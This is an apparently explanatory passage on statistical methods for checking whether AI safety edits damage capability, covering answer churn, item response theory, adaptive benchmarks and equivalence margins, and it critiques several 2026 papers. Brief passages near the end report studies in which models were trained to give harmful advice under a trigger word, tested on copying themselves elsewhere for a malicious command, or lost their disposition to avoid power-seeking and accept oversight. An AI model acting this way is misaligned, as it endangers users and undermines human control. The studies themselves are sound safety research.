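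In an invented example, a safety edit leaves accuracy unchanged on 1,000 questions because the model loses 60 correct answers and gains 60 others. Running the original model twice produces 15 flips in each direction, and removing a random direction of equal strength produces 25 each way. The edit's churn is therefore 12%, compared with 3% from repetition and 5% from the random edit, so something specific to the safety edit probably caused the additional flips.

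The researcher can then check which answers were lost. If 30 of the questions were about virology, an even spread would put about two of the 60 losses there, so finding 12 would suggest damage in that subject. After unlearning, such clusters are likely near the deleted knowledge, as the RWKU results showed. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves for simple models that the damage concentrates on examples the model represents similarly to the deleted ones, and *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern in a language model's outputs. Because a search through many subjects is likely to find one with many losses by chance, the researcher should name the subjects at risk in advance or confirm the loss on new questions.

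This takes little extra work, because the evaluation already produces an answer to every question. Singh proposes that researchers report churn beside the net change and, like Kotawala, wants them to publish the output for each item. Readers could then also check the scoring, which can greatly affect measured accuracy. Singh raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the text.

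## Ability estimates from item response theory: what they add when a model is edited

Counting flipped answers weights every question equally, even though failing a question that nearly every other model gets right may be a worse sign than failing a hard one. Item response theory accounts for such differences by estimating each model's ability and each question's properties together, from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. Researchers now use it to shorten AI benchmarks, often by more than 90%, but it is less well suited to comparing a model with an edited copy of itself.

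### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

The Rasch model, the simplest version, places each language model's ability θ and each item's difficulty b on the same scale. The probability of a right answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A language model has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if the item is 1 logit easier, and an 88% chance if it is 2 logits easier.

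Under the Rasch model, all test-takers who get the same number of items right on the same test get the same ability estimate, no matter which items they got right. If an original model and its edited copy both take the whole benchmark, their Rasch ability estimates are only their accuracies converted to another scale.

The two-parameter model adds each item's discrimination a, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

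p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

At a = 1, moving from 1 logit below an item's difficulty to 1 logit above it raises the chance of success from 27% to 73%. At a = 2, the same move raises it from 12% to 88%. The usual ability estimate is the θ that satisfies

Σ a·x = Σ a·p

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer therefore counts in proportion to its item's discrimination. As Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out, two models with equal accuracy can get different abilities, depending on which items they miss.

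Suppose a test has 50 items with a discrimination of 2 and 50 with a discrimination of 0.5, all of difficulty 0, and a model gets half of each group right. If it gets ten fewer right in the first group after an edit, its estimated ability falls by 0.39 logits. If it gets ten fewer right in the second group instead, its estimated ability falls by only 0.09 logits, although accuracy drops from 50% to 40% either way. Giving the second group less weight makes sense if it contains mislabelled questions, but is a mistake if its questions test an unusual skill that the edit damaged.

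The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter c, the chance that even a very weak model gets the item right:

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

For a question with four options, c is typically near 0.25.

### Item information and the error of an ability estimate

The precision of an ability estimate depends on how strongly each answer favours some values of θ over others. For one item, the log-likelihood of the answer is x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p). In the two-parameter model, p changes with θ at the rate a·p(1 − p), so the log-likelihood changes at the rate a(x − p). At the true ability this slope averages zero, and its variance is a² times the variance of x. That variance is the item's information:

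I = a²p(1 − p)

Information adds up over independent items. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, cite the standard result that no unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1 divided by the total information. Long tests come close to that limit, so

SE(θ) = 1 / √(ΣI)

Classical reliability gives every test-taker the same standard error, but this one depends on how well the items match the test-taker's ability.

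If a test has 100 items with discrimination a = 1, all matched to the model's ability so that p = 0.5, each item has an information of 0.25. The total is 25, which gives a standard error of 0.2 logits. The difference between two independently estimated abilities then has a standard error of √2 × 0.2, or 0.28, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times that, about 0.79 logits. Near p = 0.5, accuracy changes by about 25 points per logit, so 0.79 logits corresponds to about 20 points of accuracy. An unpaired comparison of two accuracy scores on 100 items has the same minimum detectable effect.

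If the items instead have a discrimination of 2, each one's information is 1 and the minimum detectable effect falls to 0.40 logits. Accuracy on these items must still differ by 20 points for the change to be detected. The items are more sensitive only because the same change in ability now moves accuracy twice as far, which helps if the edit shifts the ability that the scale measures.

Items that are much too easy or too hard add almost nothing, as these values calculated from the formula show.

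| Distance between ability and difficulty (logits) | Information at a = 1 | Information at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

When a = 1, 14 items whose difficulty is 4 logits from the model's ability give as much information as one item whose difficulty matches it. Highly discriminating items give the most information when their difficulty matches the model's ability, but their information also falls fastest as the gap grows. Guessing also reduces information. With a = 1 and c = 0.25, an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability gives 0.15 units of information instead of 0.25.

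A long benchmark can therefore measure ability no more precisely than a much shorter one. If a model has a 98% chance of answering each of 800 questions correctly and a 50% chance on each of another 200, and all have a = 1, the total information is about 66, the same as from 263 well-matched questions.

### Floors and ceilings

A test has a ceiling effect when models get nearly everything right, and a floor effect when they do little better than guessing. A model that scores 98% can gain at most 2 points, and one that scores 27% on four-option questions can lose only about 2 before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing. Side effects that raise the first score or lower the second therefore barely show up.

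Ability estimates seem to help separate models with scores near 0% or 100%, because the logit scale stretches out at the ends. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a right answer. On the 1,000 prompts of Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues treat this spread as additional resolution.

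The stretching adds no data, however. Suppose all 1,000 prompts were equally difficult, with a = 1. A model with one unsafe response would have an ability 1.1 logits above that of a model with three. The standard error of the difference is about 1.2 logits, so the two extra unsafe responses could easily be chance. A developer who sees ability fall by 1.1 logits after an edit, but doesn't see the standard error, might take the fall for a serious loss.

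### Fluid Benchmarking

An adaptive test chooses each question according to the answers so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues built one for language models in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025). Using published results for 102 models, they fitted the two-parameter model separately to each of six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. Every new model starts with the same item. After each answer, the program re-estimates the model's ability and selects the unused item that gives the most information at that level, until the test reaches its planned length. A right answer generally leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one.

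Hofmann and colleagues tested this during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, on 61 to 94 saved versions (checkpoints) of each of six models. To measure noise, they divided the sum of the absolute changes in score between consecutive checkpoints by the overall change, so lower values mean less noise. To measure saturation, they calculated the rank correlation between training progress and score, which is 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before. The table gives averages over all models and benchmarks.

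| Measure and method | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: accuracy, random items | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Noise: ability, random items | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Noise: ability, adaptive items | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Progress correlation: accuracy, random items | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Progress correlation: ability, random items | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
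| Progress correlation: ability, adaptive items | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Ten adaptively chosen items gave about as steady a curve as 500 random ones. Most of the noise reduction came from this selection. With 500 random items, ability estimates were slightly noisier than plain accuracy. Adaptive sets also contained fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01, compared with 0.75 in a random set of 100 MMLU questions.

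It is hard to tell from these results how small a side effect the method could detect. The noise measure is relative to a model's improvement over a whole pretraining run, from near-guessing to competence, whereas a safety edit may change accuracy by a point or two. Adaptive selection is especially useful when ability changes a lot, as it does in pretraining, because the best items for an early checkpoint are far too easy for a late one. After a safety edit, the best items are mostly the same as before. Hofmann and colleagues suggest their method could also be useful after pretraining, but they didn't test this, and they left post-trained models such as chatbots out of the calibration data.

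The method can also stop once the ability estimate is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues stopped when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. On HellaSwag, one model needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. For a safety edit, the stopping point should depend on the smallest loss of ability that matters. By the formula above, detecting a change of 0.2 logits between two separately estimated abilities requires total information of 392 for each model, which takes 392 perfectly matched items with a = 2, or 1,568 with a = 1.

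Very strong models are also hard to measure, because all the questions that no calibration model answered correctly get roughly the same maximum difficulty. A model better than those used for calibration soon reaches these questions, and the program can't rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the item properties regularly.

### When adaptive selection saved little

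Spagliardi and colleagues applied Fluid Benchmarking to their six safety benchmarks. They calibrated the items on some of the models and tested the method on ten others, repeating this for 70 to 100 random splits. They aimed for a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between abilities from the short test and scores on the full benchmark. The last column shows the better of two random methods with the same number of items.

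| Benchmark | Items in full | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

On HarmBench, random selection did at least as well as adaptive selection. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection reached 0.82 with 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues expected the largest savings where discrimination varied most between items, because adaptive selection can then pick out the best ones. SafetyBench's discriminations are among the most varied of the six, so low variation doesn't explain the failure. The small number of models may be part of the cause, since they had results from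 only 29, which left 19 to calibrate more than 11,000 items. But adaptive selection still gave a small advantage on WMDP, which had equally few models.

Like a high reliability coefficient, a correlation of 0.90 across very different models doesn't show that a short test can detect a small change in one of them. Prediction errors are more relevant. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. Their fixed 25-item test of how strictly models refuse predicted the full score with a typical error of 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 for random items. An error of 4.7 points is still larger than most of the side effects researchers report.

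Adaptive selection also helps less as tests get longer. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items gave estimates with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones. At 25 items the advantage was 4 to 21%, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

### Differences that small subsets miss

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how well shortened benchmarks distinguish between models. They compared several ways of choosing 10 to 1,000 questions, using results from hundreds of models. For each subset, they found the smallest gap in full-benchmark accuracy at which the subset ranked two models correctly at least 80% of the time.

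With ten questions, no method could do this for models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) or 6.5 on GPQA. On MMLU, the gap had to be 20 points with ten random questions and 12.5 with ten chosen by tinyBenchmarks, a method based on item response theory. With 500 questions, it had to be 2 points for both. Random sampling generally matched the other methods at about 250 questions.

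Similar models were harder to rank. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, where most scored between 27% and 40%. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to rank two models, but 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, which left 21% of the pairs too close to rank.

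Their criterion is also more lenient than the minimum detectable effect. Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, while the minimum detectable effect is 2.8. By this calculation, a subset that can rank models 2 points apart would need a gap of nearly 7 points to reliably establish a difference.

An edited copy would usually give the same answers as the original far more often than two unrelated models would. If an edit flips 4% of answers, a random subset of 25 questions will contain one flipped answer on average, and 36% of such subsets will contain none. A subset of 100 will contain about four on average. The exact version of McNemar's test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six flips, even if all of them are losses, so most 100-question subsets couldn't produce a significant result.

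Krumdick and colleagues predicted scores on tasks a model had not attempted. They collected results for 65 models on 109,564 items and estimated several abilities per model, which gave better predictions than estimating one. After 16 well-chosen items, their predictions for 112 unseen tasks were off by less than 7 points on average, and after 128 items by less than 6. This is impressive for a rough profile of a new model, but the errors are too large for checking side effects. The predictions also assume that abilities relate to tasks as they do in ordinary models, and a safety edit might change that relationship.

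### Too few models to calibrate the items

Every shortened test relies on estimated item properties, and the precision of those estimates depends mainly on how many different models have answered the items. Exams for people often have thousands of test-takers, but a benchmark may have thousands of items and only a few dozen models.

Discrimination estimates are especially unreliable. If every strong model in a small sample happens to get an item right and every weak one gets it wrong, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. To measure the problem, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of it in the second half on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Adding priors, which pull extreme estimates back toward typical values,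 raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

An adaptive test favours these items, so it will tend to overstate its precision. An item's information depends on the square of its discrimination. If the true discriminations are 68% of the estimated ones, matched items provide only 46% of the information the program counts, and the real standard error is about one and a half times the reported one.

*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools in a simulation study with 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. One tool was a neural network of the kind that *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used to analyse 41,871 items and build smaller benchmarks. The classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item properties when there were few models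 or when abilities didn't follow a normal distribution. Leaderboards often have both problems, since models cluster by family and size.

Running the same model repeatedly doesn't help much in estimating item properties. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) notes that repeated runs may reduce the noise in one model's answers but don't add new test-takers. In the paper's simulations, the errors in estimated item properties shrank with the square root of the number of models. For the same reason, dozens of edited copies of one model would add much less information to the calibration data than dozens of unrelated models.

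Takayama and Shimizu propose using the probability a model gives the correct option, instead of only whether its answer was right. These probabilities are less noisy, so fewer models are needed to estimate the items. In one simulation that started with right-or-wrong answers from 100 models, adding probabilities from 50 other models improved the item estimates slightly more than adding right-or-wrong answers from another 100. The simulation assumed that both kinds of response have the same average for a model of a given ability.

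Real data violated that assumption. For 22 models on two public leaderboards, right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. One reason is that a model giving the correct option a probability of 0.6 scores 0.6 when probabilities are used, but usually 1 when answers are marked right or wrong. If a developer took the original model's probabilities from a leaderboard and tested the edited copy on right-or-wrong answers, the edit could appear to raise ability when nothing had changed. Probabilities could still be useful for evaluating safety edits if both versions are tested the same way, because they can reveal a weaker preference for the right answer before the model starts answering incorrectly.

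### Losing the benefit of the paired design

Item response theory assumes that two models' answers are independent once their abilities are known. This is clearly wrong for an original and its edited copy. If p, the predicted probability of a correct answer, is 0.5 for some item, about half of all models at that ability level should get it right, but a particular model may get it right on more or less than half its attempts. A model may know the answer for reasons unrelated to its general ability, such as having seen the question in training, and its edited copy will probably know it too.

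Estimating the two abilities separately ignores this shared knowledge. With 1,000 matched items and a = 1, each ability has a standard error of 0.063 logits, and the minimum detectable effect for the difference is 0.25 logits, or 6.3 points of accuracy. If the edit flips only 4% of answers, a paired count on the same items can detect a change of 1.8 points. The separate ability estimates would need 12.5 times as many items to detect a change that small.

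Adaptive testing makes this worse. Once the two versions answer an item differently, the program may give them different items from then on, leaving fewer shared items for a paired comparison.

The pairing can be kept, though. For a small change, the equation for estimated ability leads to

Δθ ≈ Σ a·(x_edited − x_original) / ΣI

Only flipped answers contribute to the sum, each weighted by its item's discrimination. If ability has not changed and flips are independent, the standard error is approximately the square root of the sum of a² over the flipped items, divided by the total information. In the example with 40 flips, this gives √40/250, or 0.025 logits instead of 0.089. The minimum detectable effect falls from 0.25 to 0.07 logits, which is again 1.8 points.

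A developer can therefore use item response theory to choose questions that are informative at the original model's ability level, then give the same questions to both versions and compare their answers item by item. The developer should choose the questions using other models' results, because if they select questions that the original happened to get right, some losses after the edit will be regression toward the mean.

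### When the edit changes what a question measures

An ability estimate is a fair summary only if each item has the same relation to ability before and after the edit. Psychologists call it differential item functioning when two groups of test-takers with equal ability have different chances of success on an item. After an edit, an item functions differently if the model's chance of success on it changes by more or less than the model's overall change in ability would predict.

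Unlearning is designed to make questions on a chosen topic harder for a model without affecting the rest. In an invented example, a model takes a test of 100 short-answer questions, all with a = 1 and difficulty 0. Twenty are about virology. The model's ability is 1 logit, so it should get 73% right before unlearning. Unlearning then makes the virology questions 3 logits harder for it and leaves everything else unchanged.

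| | Virology (20 questions) | Other subjects (80 questions) | Whole test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1.00 |
| After | 12% | 73% | 61% | 0.44 |
| Predicted from the new ability | 61% | 61% | 61% | 0.44 |

The ability estimate suggests a moderate loss in every subject, but the model has lost nearly all its virology knowledge and nothing else. The estimate's standard error of 0.2 logits doesn't reveal the mistake.

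The remedy is to estimate ability from only the other 80 questions, which psychologists would call anchor items, and use it to predict the virology score. At an ability of 1 logit, the predicted score is 14.6 out of 20, but the edited model gets about 2.4. The standard error of the prediction, including the uncertainty in the estimated ability, is about 2.2 answers, so the shortfall is 5.5 standard errors. An edit that only weakened the model everywhere would show no shortfall on this test.

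This works for a group of questions chosen in advance, but much less well for single questions. An ordinary test for differential item functioning compares many test-takers in each group. One edited model gives only one right-or-wrong answer per question, or a handful with repeated runs. Testing single questions would require many models that had all undergone the same edit.

The same problem occurs when questions are translated. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same questions in up to 11 languages. To allow for some languages being harder overall, they used the items with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors. On average, 48% of the remaining items on the mathematics benchmark MGSM were still significantly easier or harder than in English, as were 32% on a multilingual version of MMLU.

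Question difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, with an average rank correlation of about 0.5 between pairs, but the correlation for discrimination was only about 0.1. As a result, the more complex item response models produced worse subsets of questions. When Dhar and colleagues selected half of the MMLU questions in one language and used them to rank new language models in another, the median correlation with the full ranking was 0.88 for the Rasch model, 0.78 for the two-parameter model and 0.73 for the three-parameter model. Selecting questions by the language models' average accuracy did as well as the Rasch model.

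A safety edit changes the model instead of the question, and most edits probably disturb results less than translation into Swahili does. But these results show that discrimination, which adaptive tests rely on most, can fail to carry over even when a question's content stays the same. A developer can't assume that values fitted to ordinary models will hold for an edited one.

Two models can also have matching abilities and still answer many items differently. Among the 8,911 pairs of models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared, 41 were so close in ability that a 40-item test couldn't separate them on any of the eight benchmarks. These 41 pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of the disagreement is noise from single answers, but every pair compared disagreed on at least 284 items. Part of the reason is that the benchmarks measure several things.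 A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 77%.

Short adaptive tests are especially likely to miss damage confined to one subject, such as the virology losses after unlearning with RMU. If the program selecting questions is equally likely to pick any MMLU question, a 50-item test will include none of the 166 virology questions 55% of the time, and so cannot detect the loss. Running the whole benchmark is usually practical for a single edited model, and Spagliardi and colleagues advise it for one-off evaluations. Short tests are more useful for monitoring dozens of checkpoints during training, with a fixed set of questions on topics near the unlearning target added to every test.

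## Claims that capability was preserved: equivalence tests and fixed margins

Finding no significant loss after a safety edit doesn't show that capability survived. In a significance test, the researcher assumes that the edit changed nothing and rejects that assumption only if the data clearly contradict it. Small or noisy samples rarely do, so measuring less makes it easier to report "no significant difference". In an equivalence test, the researcher instead assumes that the edit made a difference large enough to matter, and needs enough data to rule that out.

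### Two one-sided tests

The researcher first chooses a margin m, the size at which a change would start to matter. Let d be the observed change and SE its standard error. There are then two possibilities to rule out: a true loss of m or more, and a true gain of m or more. Ruling out both at the 5% level requires

(d + m) / SE > 1.645 and (m − d) / SE > 1.645

The threshold is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because each test is one-sided. If both conditions hold, we conclude that the true change lies between −m and +m. Both hold exactly when the 90% interval, d ± 1.645 SE, fits entirely inside the margin. The chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%, even with a 90% interval, because the true change can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

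Most developers worry only about losses, so they can use a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the lower end of the 90% interval be above −m. The two-sided equivalence test is still useful when a gain would be suspicious, as when MMLU scores rose after a model unlearned facts about celebrities.

A change can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Zephyr-7B's 1-point fall on MMLU after unlearning was significant, but its 90% interval ends at a loss of about 1.5 points, so it would pass a 2-point equivalence margin. Small tests often show neither a change nor equivalence. The July theory-of-mind result on MoToMQA, for example, was not significant but would fail a 5-point equivalence margin.

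The next table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing when the edit truly has no effect. That chance requires a margin of at least 2.93 standard errors for equivalence, or 2.49 for non-inferiority. The columns assume that 4% or 12% of answers change between right and wrong.

| Margin (points) | Equivalence, 4% change | Equivalence, 12% change | Non-inferiority, 4% change | Non-inferiority, 12% change |
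|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,400 | 10,300 | 2,500 | 7,400 |
| 2 | 860 | 2,600 | 620 | 1,900 |
| 3 | 380 | 1,100 | 270 | 820 |
| 5 | 140 | 410 | 100 | 300 |

If an edit lowers true accuracy by 1 point, showing that the loss is under 2 points requires about four times as many questions as the table lists for a 2-point margin.

### Choosing the margin

The researcher has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because any result will pass a margin chosen to be slightly wider than its interval. Kaplan did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a study of techniques that make models cheaper to run. A language model judge rated each response from 1 to 7, and Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points in advance. He chose 0.3 because pilot runs could resolve differences of about that size and because the judge had not flagged any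 effect that small as noticeable. The second reason is better, because a margin based on what the test can resolve would be wider for a worse test.

For a benchmark, the margin needs a reference point outside the experiment, such as the usual improvement between versions of a model. In Cacioli's comparison, a new version of Llama gained 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro questions and a new version of Qwen gained 2.8. A 3-point margin would therefore allow a safety edit to erase either gain. The starting score also matters, because a 2-point loss means 40% more wrong answers for a model with 95% accuracy but only 4% more for one with 50% accuracy.

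Small permitted losses also add up. If five successive edits each lower the score by 1.5 points, each can pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, yet the final model scores 7.5 points below the original. Developers can avoid this by comparing each edited model with the original instead of with the previous version.

The margin must also suit the size of the test. Kaplan used 220 prompts, which give a 90% interval of about ±0.09 rating points, narrow enough for a margin of 0.3. He found that storing the weights of a small Qwen model at 4-bit instead of 16-bit precision kept its overall quality within that margin. But some subjects had only 40 prompts, which give an interval of about ±0.22. With an interval that wide, even an unchanged model would pass a test with the same margin less than half the time.

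### Other methods' results are not a measure of noise

In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on neutral questions about threatening pictures. The training data contained no safety labels, but the models became harder to trick into harmful answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 15.9%.

The same model's MMLU score fell by 0.39 points, from 68.52% to 68.13%. Its score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text and images, fell by 0.45 points, from 50.56% to 50.11%. Yang and colleagues describe both drops as "within the normal variance of safety fine-tuning methods". They base this on an earlier paper on another method, VLGuard, in which MMLU changed by between −0.08 and +1.79 points across several configurations. Both changes are below that range, although Yang and colleagues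 place them at its lower end.

Even if the drops were inside the range, they would not necessarily be noise. A configuration of VLGuard that raises MMLU by 1.79 points may really have improved the model, so the range mixes real effects with chance and doesn't show how much a score varies when nothing has changed. If being inside the range were enough, a new method could do as much damage as the worst earlier one and still count as normal. Counting the changed answers, running the original model again or repeating the training would give a proper estimate of noise.

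Yang and colleagues don't report the number of questions, but the MMMU scores match 455 and 451 correct answers out of 900, the size of that benchmark's validation set. If they used the full MMLU test of about 14,000 questions, the model answered about 55 fewer questions correctly on it. The table shows the largest loss that a non-inferiority test could not rule out, under different assumptions about how many answers changed.

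| Assumption | MMLU (points) | MMMU (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of answers changed | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 12% of answers changed | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Unpaired comparison of the averages | 1.3 | 4.3 |

The MMLU fall is statistically significant if no more than about 5.6% of answers changed, so it may well be real. But the result also supports the claim that the loss is less than 1 point with either share of changed answers in the table, which is more useful than the paper's claim.

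The MMMU result is much weaker evidence, although the drop is nearly the same size. The drop is four questions, and the published averages are compatible with a loss of more than 4 points. This matters because MMMU is closer than the other benchmark to the image questions used in training.

Yang and colleagues also cite MM-Vet, a test of several visual abilities, as evidence that capability was preserved. Their table compares three safety methods on it but has no scores for the unedited models, so it can't show whether capability changed. They ran the MMLU and MMMU comparison on only one of their six models.

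### A clear loss described as slight

*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) aims to make models refuse dangerous requests more supportively, for example by suggesting a coping step and a helpline. It tests both a long system prompt and fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on 7,019 examples. It describes fine-tuning's effects on general ability as a "slight decrease" of about 4 points on MMLU and a "slight increase" of 3 points on HellaSwag.

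The HellaSwag figure is a mistake. According to their own table, the score rose from 63.77% to 64.05%, which is 0.28 points.

The paper's standard errors make it possible to work out how many questions each test had. Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives

N = p(1 − p) / SE²

For HellaSwag, p is 0.6377 and the standard error is 0.0048, which implies an N of about 10,000, consistent with the full set of 10,042. The MMLU standard errors also imply an N close to the full test. The intervals below are calculated without pairing, so they are probably wider than necessary.

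| Change | Size (points) | 90% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, MMLU | −4.23 | −5.0 to −3.5 |
| Fine-tuning, HellaSwag | +0.28 | −0.8 to +1.4 |
| Safety prompt, HellaSwag | −4.97 | −6.1 to −3.8 |

The gain on HellaSwag is within noise, and the interval is narrow enough to show that any change was under 1.5 points. So the paper's other description of this result, "almost unchanged", is accurate.

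The loss on MMLU is more than nine standard errors from zero, and its whole confidence interval lies beyond a 3-point margin. The model's share of wrong answers rose from 15.6% to 19.8%, an increase of more than a quarter. The safety prompt also lowered the HellaSwag score by about 5 points compared with a standard prompt, although the abstract says that prompting preserved performance on other tasks.

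Barmina and colleagues argue that better refusals justify the loss in benchmark scores, especially in services for people in crisis. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the loss is small. Setting a margin in advance would have separated the question of whether the loss is small from the question of whether it is acceptable. With a margin of 5 points, the MMLU result would have barely passed and the HellaSwag result with the safety prompt would have failed. Without a margin, readers can't tell how large a loss the researchers would have considered too much.

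The cause of the MMLU loss is also uncertain, because there is no control model fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary conversation.

### What an average over eight benchmarks hides

Researchers often combine several benchmarks into one capability score. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, which tests a way to stop bad behaviour from spreading. They trained a model on documents describing a mode, marked by an invented word, in which AI systems misbehave. They then fine-tuned it to give harmful advice in that mode and tested it without the marker. The treated models misbehaved less than untreated ones.

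O'Brien and colleagues checked whether a loss of capability explained this by averaging the models' scores on eight benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, GSM8K and AIME 2025. Most individual scores were similar across treatments. They rightly conclude only that catastrophic capability losses are not an obvious explanation for their results.

Averaging makes the result more precise. If the errors of k benchmarks are independent, the standard error of their average is

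SE = (1/k) × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_k²)

The eight benchmarks differ greatly in how noisy they are. If they were equally noisy, their average would have only 35% of the standard error of each one. At their usual lengths, and with 50% accuracy on each, the average has a calculated standard error of about 1.3 points. The 30 AIME problems account for roughly 80% of the average's variance, and leaving them out would cut the standard error to about 0.7 points.

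O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of each model, one each on advice in plain English, German, capital letters, verse and Shakespearean English. The paper's error bars show the standard error across the five versions, which captures the effect of writing style and some training noise. They leave out variation from the choice of benchmark questions, because all five versions answered the same ones, and variation in the earlier training on documents, which the five versions share.

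An average can also hide a large loss. Each benchmark contributes one eighth of the score, so a 16-point drop on one lowers the average by only 2 points, and a gain elsewhere can cancel that. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan's follow-up study, reports an example involving behaviour rather than capability. After a model was trained on harmful medical advice, its overall score on seven traits fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4. But its score for not seeking power or resources fell by about 18 points, and its score for accepting human oversight fell by about 16, though the second drop was only borderline significant.

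O'Brien and colleagues guarded against this by also plotting all eight benchmarks separately. They did the same with personality tests. An average would have been misleading there because, when the prompt contained the marker, agreeableness and conscientiousness fell while extraversion and neuroticism rose.

A stricter approach is to require every benchmark to pass its own non-inferiority test. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because if the overall claim is false, at least one benchmark has an unacceptable loss, and that benchmark has at most a 5% chance of passing. But harmless edits will often fail. If each of eight independent tests has an 80% chance of passing, all eight pass only 17% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about twice as many questions per benchmark. A practical compromise is to set in advance a narrow margin for the average and a wider one for each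 benchmark.

### Null runs and positive controls

A test that can't detect differences between models will make any two of them look equivalent. For example, one of O'Brien and colleagues' safety tests offers a model the chance to copy itself to another computer in return for running a malicious database command. No model ran the command in more than one of 100 attempts, whatever its training, and the researchers rightly call the test uninformative.

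*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends reporting a null result together with the smallest effect the test could have detected. It also recommends comparing that result with a null run, in which nothing relevant has changed, and a positive control, in which the researcher knows that something relevant has changed.

Kaplan's study of cheaper models included two null runs, which compared outputs that should not differ in quality. In the first, the unmodified model answered every prompt twice, and the average ratings differed by 0.05 points, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08. In the second, a 4-bit copy of the model proposed words, and the full-precision model accepted or replaced them under a rule that leaves its output probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding errors. Any real difference in quality would therefore point to a software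 fault. During development, this check exposed two faults that would otherwise have looked like effects on quality.

The second null run, with a Llama model, gave a difference of −0.14 points, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. A significance test would show a loss, although the method shouldn't cause one. The result could be chance or another fault. Either way, the whole interval is within the 0.3-point margin, so the difference correctly passes the equivalence test as too small to matter.

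For positive controls, Kaplan used two shortcuts that skip some of the model's layers. Earlier runs had measured losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points. The new test detected both losses and ranked them correctly, but measured them as about twice as large. Kaplan attributes this to random sampling and the added harder problems. The controls therefore show that the test can detect a loss, but not that the loss will be the same size under other conditions.

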